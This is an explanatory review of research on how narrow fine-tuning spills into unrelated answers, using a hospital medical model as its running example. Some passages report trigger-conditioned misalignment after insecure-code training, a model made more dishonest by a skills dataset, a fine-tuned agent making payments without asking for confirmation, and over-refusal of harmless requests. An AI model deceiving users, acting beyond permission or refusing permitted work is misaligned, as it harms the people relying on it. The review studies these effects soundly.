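Fine-tuning may change a model's answers on an unrelated subject in ways that have little to do with the content of the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 answers naming teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative.

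Both fine-tuned models and the original then answered nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9. Terry had registered the questions in advance and compared the probabilities the models gave to each number. The original put at least 95% of the probability on one number for all but one question. The fine-tuned models spread theirs more widely and sometimes gave very different answers. For example, the original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, whereas both fine-tuned models occasionally rated theirs at 1. They also often gave 0 for support of the US immigration enforcement agency, where the original gave 5.

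But the two fine-tuned models mostly changed in the same way, and the change was not clearly liberal or conservative. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. If Terry had trained only the southern model, its increased support for gun rights would have looked like evidence for the hypothesis. But support also increased in the coastal model, which served as a control, so southern teams were not needed for that change.

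Terry suggests two other explanations. The original model normally replies that it has no personal opinions, and the training data consisted entirely of opinions, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to express them. These models may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, some replies contradicted the rating and others made no sense. The coastal model explained one rating on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A third model trained on one-word factual answers might have helped separate the two explanations, because it would have had the same kind of training without the opinions.

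A larger experiment makes a general effect of training more plausible. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used either prompts or training to push models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking. The other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of this was drift, the researchers' term for a characteristic change that occurs whichever trait they target. In one Qwen model, drift moved behaviour back towards how the model behaved before it was trained as an assistant. If the same happened to Terry's models, they would have lost some of the assistant's usual caution about politics whichever teams they learned. The researchers studied traits, not knowledge, and ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

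Drift is a less likely explanation of the bird-name results. A general loss of coherence or caution might make a model give a wrong number of states, but it would not explain why both the number and the invention it names fit the nineteenth century.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a related effect in a product, where its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

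The main source was an optional personality called "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The company compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers without them. This score applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as creature words became more common in answers with the instruction, they increased by almost the same proportion in answers without it.

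The habit could also spread through later supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. It found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The parallel rise during reinforcement learning supports direct transfer from the Nerdy answers to others, while the increase in GPT-5.5 may owe more to the recycled examples. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy score, which would have been the clearest test. It also gives percentage increases without the words' starting frequency, so "goblin" could still have been rare after a rise of 175%.

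GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. The company had retired the personality in March 2026. It removed the score that favoured the words, filtered them out of training data, and instructed its coding agent, Codex, not to use them.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a laboratory parallel in which two models learned four behaviours under a fixed system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's message. The behaviours spread less widely when the prompt described a persona further from the model's default one. Nerdy is a playful mentor but still a helpful assistant, so it may have been close enough to ChatGPT's default for the habit to spread easily. Similarly, if a developer trains a medical model under the instruction "You are a careful clinical assistant", its medical habits may persist after the instruction is removed.

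### Knowledge, setting and style

A goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong. A programmer who asks about a bug may get correct advice with an odd image in it, so this is a habit of style and not an over-applied piece of knowledge. The other experiments differ in the same respect, and a medical model could show each kind of change:

| What carries over | Example from the experiments | Possible equivalent in a medical model | Question that might reveal it |
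|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the training data | Vermilion sand | Reading a party host as an organism that carries a parasite | "Our host was exhausted by Sunday. Who is that?" |
| An assumed time or place | 38 states in the US | Treating the year of the clinical notes as the present | "Which phones came out this year?" |
| An attitude | Pro-Israel political answers | Seeing a health risk in everything | "Should I take up the trumpet?" |
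| Style | Goblins in metaphors | Writing in the clipped phrases of a case note | "Write a birthday message for my sister." |

Only the priming study shows newly learned content appearing where it doesn't belong, and that content was a single word, which is much simpler than the knowledge a medical model acquires from a year of notes. In the nineteenth-century answers, GPT-4.1 mentioned the telegraph, which it had knowledge of before it was trained on bird names. Fine-tuning made it answer as if that knowledge were current. This is over-application in a broad sense, because the model applied the period of the bird names to a question about the present. The political answers after training on food fit the definition of over-application less well, because they aren't culinary knowledge.

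The difference affects how testers score a reply. They can usually record the answer for misplaced content in advance. To test for an assumed date, they need to know when the clinical notes were written and choose questions whose answers have changed since. If the notes end in 2015 and the fine-tuned model names the latest phones of 2015, it has probably taken its date from the notes, provided the original model names newer phones. Changes of attitude and style rarely have a single answer, so people will have to read those replies.

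### How far the laboratory results apply

All the laboratory experiments here used very narrow training. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that their results may not apply to how AI companies train their products. A company trains on a broad mixture of data, so the loss penalises strange behaviour on many subjects, whereas training on a set of bird names leaves behaviour on almost all other subjects unchecked. Narrow training can also make its topic so prominent that it influences the model where it isn't relevant. What the model learns this way may also be fragile and disappear when the context changes.

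The post supports the point about prominence with an anecdote from one of its writers, who fine-tuned models on invented documents to teach them false facts. The models sometimes mentioned those facts in conversations that had little to do with them. An informal look at the models' internal layers suggested the facts were active before anyone asked about them. When the training mixed the invented documents with general text, the models still treated the facts as true, but the facts seemed less prominent. This work is unpublished and comes without figures, but it fits the argument that narrow data encourages spillover.

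The goblin habit is good evidence that such effects also occur outside the laboratory. GPT-5.4 was a general product with broad training, and the rewards applied only under one personality, yet the habit appeared elsewhere. Ye and colleagues mention another product case: after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it emerged that a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest. Both cases show that broad training doesn't always confine a style or an attitude to the context where the model learned it. Neither involved facts appearing in the wrong place, so whether broad training would confine specialised knowledge remains an open question. Repeated rewards and recycled answers also reinforced the goblin habit, and neither would be present if a hospital fine-tuned a model once on clinical notes.

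One reader commented on the post that all training after pretraining is narrow, and the reply was that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. The post acknowledges that its objection is weaker for customers who fine-tune a model on narrow data and then use it, such as a hospital with a medical model. The hospital's notes, letters and discharge summaries are far more varied than 208 requests for a bird species, but far less varied than ChatGPT's training data.

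Developers could find out how much that variety matters for their own model by fine-tuning three copies and giving them the same test. The first would be trained on the clinical notes alone and the second on the same notes mixed with general examples, with each note appearing the same number of times in both. The third would be trained on the notes plus extra medical text, to show whether any improvement in the second came from the general examples or just from more training.

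## Why specialised training reaches ordinary inputs

That experiment could show whether varied data helps, but it wouldn't explain why training on clinical notes would change an answer about a party host. There are three main explanations. The training examples may never show where the specialised knowledge stops applying. Fine-tuning may push the model towards its new subject whatever the input. Or the model may use the same weights for specialised and ordinary answers, so that changing one changes the other. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, but they suggest different remedies. Nearly all the evidence for these explanations comes from related effects or very simple models.

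### Examples that never show the limit

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on just six examples:

| Input | Target answer |
|---|---|
| "The host showed no symptoms. What is a host?" | An organism that carries a parasite |
| "The resident changed the dose. Who is that?" | A doctor in training |
| "The discharge from the wound is yellow. What is discharge?" | Fluid that leaves the wound |
| "The blood culture was negative. Is that good news?" | Yes: the laboratory found no bacteria |
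| "The X-ray findings are impressive. Is that good news?" | Probably not: something looks abnormal |
| "The patient's stool is formed. What does that mean?" | It is solid |

All six answers follow from both the rule "always use the medical sense" and the rule "use the medical sense when the text is about medicine". If the model gives each target answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 6 × (−ln 0.9), or about 0.63, whichever rule it has learned. A thousand more clinical examples would not distinguish between the two rules either.

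Adding one ordinary example would give a model that uses the medical sense of "host" only in medical text a lower loss than a model that always uses it. Suppose the seventh input is "Our host was exhausted by Sunday. Who is that?" and the target is "The person we stayed with". The first model might give this answer a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of 0.74. The second might give it 0.05, for a total loss of 3.63.

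One-sided data explains why training would fail to correct over-application, but not why it appears. The loss on the six examples is no lower for "always" than for the conditional rule, and the original model probably already had something close to the conditional rule.

Still, experiments show that the balance of examples matters. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines Tülu 3, an Ai2 assistant whose training data is all public. About 250 of the training examples pair a question about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the aeroplane, with an answer that rejects the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

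The researchers then trained models on different numbers of false claims to reject and true claims to accept. Removing false claims or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true claims, and all the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The 250 questions belonged to a larger set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to disagree with users. Leaving out the rest of that set also reduced the wrong rejections, so the 250 questions were only part of the cause.

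Another fault in Tülu 3 is closer to over-application. Of the roughly 940,000 prompts in its training data, 220 were about its own identity. The model sometimes applied a correct fact about itself to other companies' models, saying that Ai2 had made them too.

Research on software tools shows that the missing examples have to match the fault precisely. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), the task was to call a tool when one suited the request and to decline otherwise.

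Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B correctly refused to make a call for 88.8% of unsuitable requests. Fine-tuning it on a mixture with refusals filtered out lowered this to 75.0%. With the refusals left in, the model refused almost everything, and its accuracy on one set of requests that did need a call fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

They then tried two ways of teaching the model when to decline. Adding tasks that lacked the necessary tool left the figure at 75.0%. Adding tasks that offered a tool on the right topic that could not do the job raised it to 89.6%. The second set resembled the test, where tools were available but did not match the request. *GPT4Tools* (2023) had reported that models trained only on examples with tool calls tend to call tools too readily.

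The near misses also increased the number of payments, cancellations and refunds that the model made without asking for confirmation, from 24 to 64 on 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools. Examples that teach a model one limit can evidently weaken another. These results concern whether a model calls a tool, not how it uses specialised knowledge.

Developers can look for one-sided data by listing the ambiguous words in their test and counting how often the training set uses each one in its everyday sense. If "host" appears 400 times and always means an organism, the data gives the model no reason to keep the other sense. Word counts will miss subtler cues, such as sentence length or tone. For those, Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF:

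1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each training question and ten of each answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code".
2. The tool groups similar descriptions of questions.
3. Given a faulty answer, it finds the 1,000 answer descriptions in the training data that most resemble the fault.
4. It counts which kinds of question led to those answers, and reports the commonest kind that also fits the faulty exchange.

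When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code, the tool linked this to formal vocabulary, which occurred in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single set of coding exercises. A match like this is only a correlation, so to test the cause, developers can add ordinary examples for half of their ambiguous words and retrain. If over-application decreases for those words but not for the other half, the model has learned a list of exceptions. If it decreases for both halves, the model has probably learned something more like the conditional rule.

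### A constant push towards the training subject

A model may come to always use the medical sense of a word because that rule is easier to learn than one that depends on context. If every training example is about medicine, the model can lower its loss by activating its medical associations on all inputs, and no example penalises it for doing so on non-medical ones.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found signs of such a push. Their method compares activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of a model to the next:

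1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activations in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all the samples. Effects specific to one text mostly cancel out, leaving one vector for each position that represents what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.
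4. Translate the vectors into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and records which tokens it then predicts.
5. Add a scaled copy of a vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests, and compare the answers with the training data.

One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the vector added, it wrote about high-growth stocks. In another model, trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope found words such as "Culinary".

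The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Averaged by type of training and original model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the training subject. An AI agent that received the translated vectors and could send the models five prompts identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the vectors did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

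Readable traces need not affect a model's answers, so Minder and colleagues also removed the push to see what changed. They kept the fine-tuned model running but replaced its activations along one direction, the average difference δ, with those of the original model:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖²

Here h stands for the activations at one position, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a vector along δ. Suppose activations had only two numbers and δ pointed along the first. If the original model had (1, 3) and the fine-tuned model had (5, 2), the result would be (1, 2), with the first number from the original model and the second from the fine-tuned one.

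The researchers tried this on models trained on three sets of false facts, starting from Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and a small Llama 3.2 model. (The Llama model has 8 billion weights according to the paper's text and 1 billion according to its figures.) Removing the push raised the loss on the training documents for all three models, so the push had been helping there. On unrelated web text, removing it lowered the loss for Qwen and Llama, so it had been making their predictions worse.

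Gemma was an exception, as its loss on web text rose slightly, by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting any of the original ones disrupted the model. Gemma's result therefore doesn't show whether the push did harm.

A higher loss on web text does not show that a model would give a wrong answer about a party host. The training was also extremely narrow. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models with broad chat training. Models adapted more realistically to a professional field had weaker traces that were only partly detectable, and a hospital's model would probably be one of these.

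### How one added vector can change many answers

In out-of-context reasoning, a model applies what its training data implied to quite different questions. Research on this suggests how a push could have such wide effects. Wang, Engels and colleagues (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several such tasks. In one, the model learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then had to name the hidden city and answer questions about it. In another, it learned to choose the safer or the riskier of two options, then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

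The researchers used LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vector BAx that it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson and the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along the same line, whereas they would have pointed in many directions if LoRA responded differently to each input. For a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to that line included "cautious" and "lowering".

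Wang and colleagues then trained a single vector to add to the model's activations instead of using LoRA. On the tasks about risk, cities and mathematical functions, the vector worked at least as well as LoRA. They propose that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many kinds of answer, so one vector that activates such a concept will alter all those answers. Similarly, a vector that activates "medicine" could affect which meaning the model uses for "host", "resident" and "discharge", even if the training data contained only one of those words.

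If the vector added the same amount of evidence for a medical answer on every input, it would lower the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged. The specialist model in the invented hospital example had this pattern. Keng and Sun found that two components of a medical model pushed strongly towards the answer "jargon", which also fits the idea.

But an added vector doesn't always act everywhere. For the cities and functions, the researchers added it only at the tokens of the code name, so the model still needed the right cue. They also trained a vector to make the model take risks only when a trigger phrase was present. They added this vector to every prompt, with or without the phrase, and the model still behaved differently in the two cases with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task. Later layers can evidently combine a constant vector with information from the prompt.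 (Neither this vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, which was the real test of out-of-context reasoning.)

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which training changes which of a model's existing behaviours it expresses. If so, a medical model could keep its ability to answer as a layperson but use it less often. The demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show only that training can have this effect.

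Nor does every fine-tuned model amount to an original model plus a vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows mathematically that fine-tuning and added vectors can produce different functions. The best evidence on how much a constant contributes in models that people actually release comes from Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*. They examined 31 small models that 26 groups had fine-tuned to choose between labels, for example to route a customer's request. For each changed weight matrix, they split the effect of fine-tuning into two parts:

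ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄)

ΔW is the change in the matrix, x is the matrix's input and x̄ is the average input over 300 prompts. The term ΔWx̄ is the same for every prompt, while ΔW(x − x̄) depends on the prompt.

Of the 31 models, 22 gained between 8 and 25 percentage points from fine-tuning. In 20 of these, the constant part alone produced a gain of 4.5 to 10.7 points. But when Dang and Ngo removed the constant part and kept the rest, the 22 models retained a median of 94% of their gain. The constant part could produce much of the improvement, but the models had also learned most of it in another way.

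That redundancy matters for diagnosing over-application. A hospital could make the same split and run its test on both versions of its model. If the version with only the constant part interprets party hosts as organisms, the constant part is enough to cause the fault. If removing the constant part also eliminates the fault, that part is necessary too, and removing it might be a simple repair. But the fault could survive the removal, as the gains did in Dang and Ngo's models. They measured accuracy on the kind of task the models were built for, so nobody knows yet what the split would show about specialised knowledge on ordinary inputs.

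### Weights that serve both kinds of answer

Even without a constant push, training can change a model's answers to ordinary inputs, because those answers depend on weights that the training had to change. The smallest example is a model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Its answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, which we can treat as a score for the medical sense of a word.

Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the score on the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the training error. The second weight has no effect on the score for (1, 0), so training raises θ₁ by 1 and leaves θ₂ alone. The weight change is Δ = (1, 0), and the score on any other input x changes by Δ · x:

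| Input | Calculation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training example | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 | 0 |

All three inputs have length 1, so the differences come only from their directions. The input (0.6, 0.8) points partly the same way as the training example and receives 60% of the change. The input (0, 1) is at right angles to the training example and receives none.

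A different weight change, (1, −0.75), would also raise the score on (1, 0) by 1, but would leave the score on (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because the training set contains nothing about (0.6, 0.8). This weight change would also lower the score on (0, 1) by 0.75.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that a similar result holds for more complicated models under certain conditions. Their theorem sets a minimum for spillover:

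spillover ≥ c′ × (γ‖r₀‖ ÷ ασ_max)²

The table defines each term and gives its value in the two-weight example, where we measure spillover only on the input (0.6, 0.8).

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Half the average squared change in the model's answers on a chosen set of other inputs | ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 |
| ‖r₀‖ | The overall size of the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training | 1 |
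| σ_max | The largest change in the answers to the fine-tuning examples that a weight change of length 1 can cause | 1 |
| γ | The overlap: the smallest typical change in the answers to the other inputs that a weight change of length 1 can cause, if it lies in a direction that the fine-tuning examples produce | 0.6 |
| α | A fixed number that scales the model's output | 1 |
| c′ | A positive constant that is the same for all models and data | Not specified |

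The overlap needs a more exact definition. For each input x, let Jₓ (the Jacobian) list how fast the answer changes as each weight changes. The Jacobians of the fine-tuning examples, in all their combinations, form a set of directions called the fine-tuning tangent space. Then

γ² = minimum over v of [average of ‖Jₓv‖² ÷ ‖v‖²]

where v is any non-zero direction in the tangent space and the average runs over the other inputs. In the example, Jₓ is just x and the only direction is (1, 0), so γ² is 0.36.

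The proof combines three facts. To remove errors of size ‖r₀‖, training must move the weights by at least a distance proportional to ‖r₀‖ ÷ ασ_max. As long as the weights stay close to their original values, nearly all of this movement lies in the tangent space. Each unit of movement in that space changes the other answers by at least γ. Multiplying the distance by γ and squaring gives the bound.

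### Why small weight changes are not enough

In the two-weight example, keeping the weights close to their original values does not prevent spillover, because (1, 0) is already the shortest weight change that teaches the model the new answer. A penalty on movement might stop training halfway, at (0.5, 0). This would reduce the spillover on (0.6, 0.8) to 0.3, but the model would also learn only half of the new answer. The ratio of spillover to learning would still be 0.6. The solution with no spillover on that input, (1, −0.75), has length 1.25, so it is further from the original weights than (1, 0).

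Awasthi and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They trained simple models on data from two populations, A and B, then changed the correct answers for a few examples from A and measured how far the models' answers on B moved. With 100 changed examples, a penalty on movement made the weights of a model with one attention layer change much less. Answers on B still moved a lot when the two populations overlapped strongly.

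*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the damage from fine-tuning as the squared distance the weights move multiplied by the "directional sharpness", which measures how steeply the loss curves in that direction. Halving the distance in the same direction would cut the damage to a quarter. However, according to the paper's theorem, the weights must move some minimum distance for the model to learn the new answers.

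### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between an answer and its target, but language models normally train on log-probability loss. The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's answers change almost linearly with them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a penalty on weight movement can keep language models in this near-linear range, but too strong a penalty may make them worse at the new task.

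The number of examples is a more serious limit. Because γ depends on the direction with the least effect on other inputs, adding training examples can lower it but never raise it. A year of clinical notes would probably include some direction that hardly affects ordinary answers, so the guaranteed minimum spillover would be close to zero, although the actual spillover could still be large. The experiments used at most 100 fine-tuning examples and models far simpler than any language model.

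The theorem also measures any change in an answer, good or bad. It doesn't predict that "host" will come to mean an organism, and a small shift might leave the model's final choice unchanged.

Finally, Awasthi and colleagues tested whether inputs far from the training data are safe from spillover. They increased the spread of population B, which moved its examples further from A, and found that spillover grew. This is not very surprising, because larger inputs produce larger changes in score. In the two-weight model, doubling the input (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6) moves it further from the training example and doubles the change in its score. The experiment shows that distance between inputs is a poor guide to spillover in these models. The result may not carry over to a language model trained on clinical questions and then asked about football, because those questions differ in more than scale.

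Evidence from a language model also supports this. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared the gradients of 500 pairs of sentences in Llama-2-7B and found that similarity between the inputs did not predict whether they would change the LoRA weights in similar directions. The comparison did not measure spillover.

Developers with access to the original model's weights can test this explanation before they fine-tune. To predict which ordinary items will shift towards the medical reading, they calculate how a small training step on a sample of clinical notes would change each item's score for the specialised answer minus its score for the general answer. Shared weights are a likely cause if the same items later fail, but a constant push is more likely if nearly all the items shift by a similar amount.

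### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | Mixing general text into the training data | Keeping the weight changes small | Inputs far from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided examples | Helps only if the text shows where the specialised knowledge does not apply | Does not help, because a small change can fit either rule | At risk wherever the learned cue appears |
| Constant push | Helps, because the push makes predictions on other subjects worse | Helps little, because one added vector can be enough | At risk everywhere, though not equally |
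| Shared weights | Helps if the text depends on the same weights as the inputs at risk | Reduces spillover, but also what the model learns | At risk if they depend on the same weights, whatever their subject |

The explanations conflict most clearly over the effect of adding general text to the training data. If a constant push causes the fault, almost any varied text should reduce it, and Minder and colleagues did find that adding web text weakened the traces of fine-tuning. If one-sided data is the cause, most general text should do little, because it seldom contains a party host or a resident's parking complaint.

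*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of excessive refusals, supports the second prediction. It compared two sets of harmless examples for use in safety training. One contained about 22,000 general instructions, and the other contained 248 requests written around the features that had triggered refusals in the harmful training data. Models trained with the general set still refused many harmless requests, while training with the 248 matched requests substantially reduced these refusals.

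The two findings may both be right, because they measure different things. General text could remove a push that is detectable on random web pages, yet leave the model unable to distinguish a harmless use of a trigger word from a harmful one. The two-weight example shows how this could happen. Suppose developers add (0, 1) to the training set, with its original score as the target. Gradient descent still arrives at (1, 0), and the score on (0.6, 0.8) still rises by 0.6. If they instead add (0.6, 0.8) with its original score as the target, gradient descent arrives at (1, −0.75), and the score on (0.6, 0.8) does not change.

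There is little evidence that restricting training to small updates is enough to keep its effects from reaching ordinary inputs. In the tasks about cities and functions, Wang and colleagues found that LoRA on a single layer could produce out-of-context reasoning where LoRA on all layers almost entirely failed to. They think the single layer left less room for memorising the training set. The wider effect was the goal in those tasks, but the same restriction could also spread an unwanted effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None reduced misbehaviour on other subjects without raising the training loss.

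The effects of training on distant inputs are the hardest to explain with a constant push. If the push acted equally on all answers, learning about "vermilion" should have affected sentences about jobs almost as much as sentences about sand, but priming was much weaker outside the keyword's theme. A constant push could still fit this result because, as the trigger experiment showed, later layers can make a constant vector matter in some contexts and not in others. That flexibility also makes the explanation harder to refute. Shared weights are compatible with both the limited reach of "vermilion" and the wide reach of the bird names, but only measuring the overlap in those models would show whether they explain either.

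A fourth copy in the experiment on clinical notes would help separate the explanations. It would be trained on the notes and on ordinary examples that use clinical words in their everyday senses, in the same quantity as the second copy's general examples. If the second and fourth copies improved equally on new ambiguous words, a constant push would be the better explanation. If the fourth improved much more, that would favour one-sided data or shared weights. The forecast from the original model's weights could then help distinguish those two by showing whether the improvement was greatest on the items that depended most on the same weights as the added examples.

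## Choosing training data that teaches the limits

The second copy in that experiment, trained with added general text, takes the least preparation because developers can use any large public collection. The fourth takes more work because people have to write the ordinary examples. Developers can also label the clinical examples, control how many new facts the model has to learn, or introduce the field's text during pretraining. No published study appears to have tested any of these designs on over-application by a specialist model, so the evidence comes from studies of related effects, such as forgetting and bad behaviour.

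### Mixing in general text

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of mixing general text into the training data of three small models that were learning false facts from 40,000 invented documents. They kept all the documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. They compared activations again to see how strongly each model was still pushed towards its training subject.

Adding one web sample for every ten documents, the smallest amount tested, weakened the push considerably. With equal amounts of each, the AI agents that examined the models scored no higher on average than the grade for naming the broad subject. With twice as much web text as documents, adding the difference vector to a model's activations hardly made its answers more like the training data. Some related words could still be read from Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

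Llama 3.2 1B stopped over-applying the false facts after the smallest addition of general text, but it also learned them less well. The other two models had the same problem, but to a much smaller degree. A developer should therefore reduce the general text if under-application rises.

General text can also improve specialist skill. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replaying general data made training on the target field up to 1.87 times as data-efficient. The controlled experiments used models with 150 million weights and only 4 million tokens from the field. The benefit was greatest for fields rare in pretraining.

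But neither study tested ordinary inputs close to the specialised field, where random text is least likely to help. A web page may use "host" in its everyday sense, but the subject is usually obvious long before the word appears. A model can learn from many such pages and still misread a short question in which only one word shows the context.

*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that should answer only when a supplied text supports the answer. Training with unhelpful texts matched to the questions reduced the median rate of unsupported answers to 0%. When the training used random wrong documents instead, the rate was about 67%, although accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed.

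General data can even hide a fault from a test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were harmful when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not remove this effect either.

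For a medical model, the equivalent of the code template is an ordinary input that contains medical words. If the model stops over-applying medical knowledge to unrelated subjects but still does so with words such as "host", adding more general text is unlikely to help.

### Boundary examples

A boundary example is an ordinary input close to the field, paired in the training set with its general answer. Developers can write these examples in the same way as the matched pairs in the test, and include the specialist half of each pair too. For a hospital with 10,000 clinical examples and a list of 60 ambiguous words, a first recipe might look like this:

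| Training examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical examples | 10,000 |
| General text | 1,000 |
| Ordinary inputs with an ambiguous word (40 words, 10 each) | 400 |
| Specialist inputs that match them | 400 |
| Ordinary questions from adjacent fields, such as veterinary medicine | 100 |
| Specialist questions that match them | 100 |
| Total | 12,000 |

The 500 ordinary boundary examples make up only about 4% of the set. The original model can draft the answers, which keeps their style close to its own, but people should check them.

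The recipe leaves out 20 of the 60 words so that developers can test whether the model has learned more than a list of exceptions. It also leaves out all everyday questions in medical vocabulary, such as the one about haemorrhaging goals, and all questions on unrelated subjects. If over-application falls on the 20 new words but not on the football question, the model has learned to be careful with ambiguous words but not to identify what the user needs. Developers can then add questions like it to the training data, but they will need another unseen type of question to test the result.

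Too many ordinary examples can cause under-application. Suppose a model is trained on 100 medical and 25 ordinary inputs but can't detect the cue that separates them. It gets the lowest loss by giving the medical answer a probability of 80% on all 125, so it over-applies its medical knowledge to the 25 ordinary ones. With 200 ordinary inputs, the best probability for the medical answer falls to 33%. The general answer is then more likely on all 300 inputs, so the model gets the 100 medical ones wrong.

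In signal detection terms, the extra examples have moved the criterion (how readily the model applies its specialised knowledge) without improving sensitivity (how well it distinguishes inputs that need that knowledge from those that don't). This shift can be extreme, as with the tool-calling model that learned to refuse almost everything. Pairing each ordinary input with a specialist one limits the shift, and clearer cues give the model a difference it can learn. Developers can also train copies with, say, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, then compare how often each copy applies the knowledge where it doesn't belong and how often it fails to apply it where it does.

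*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) has already proposed training on boundary examples for specialised knowledge, where shared vocabulary hides different mechanisms, such as neural networks in neuroscience and in machine learning. The best available test of the idea comes from Li and colleagues, who trained models on worked examples of a rule. In some prompts the rule applied to the question, and in others the text showed that the rule was private or not in use.

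The researchers measured how often a model gave the real-world answer rather than the false rule's, ignoring replies that matched neither. Qwen3-8B scored 27.5% before this training and 34.0% after it. When the researchers left all the prompts in which the rule did not apply out of the training data, the score fell to 17.3%, so one-sided training made the fault worse than in the original model. The full training also raised the model's score on a separate test of following valid rules from 69.7% to 76.0%, so it did not make the model too reluctant to use them.

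The benefit varied widely. Llama3.1-8B improved from 20.5% to 43.3%, but Qwen3-4B did not improve. Qwen3-8B gained 6.4 points, but only 3.2 when the researchers heavily reworded the statement about the rule's scope. Variety in the training data mattered more than strict matching. Removing the pairs that varied the false rule or its presentation lowered the score by 7.7 points, while removing the pairs that contrasted a valid rule with an invalid one lowered it by 2.8. Developers should therefore vary the subjects and wording of their ordinary examples, not just swap one word in a template. However, these models learned to judge a rule in the prompt, whereas a specialist model has to judge knowledge stored in its weights.

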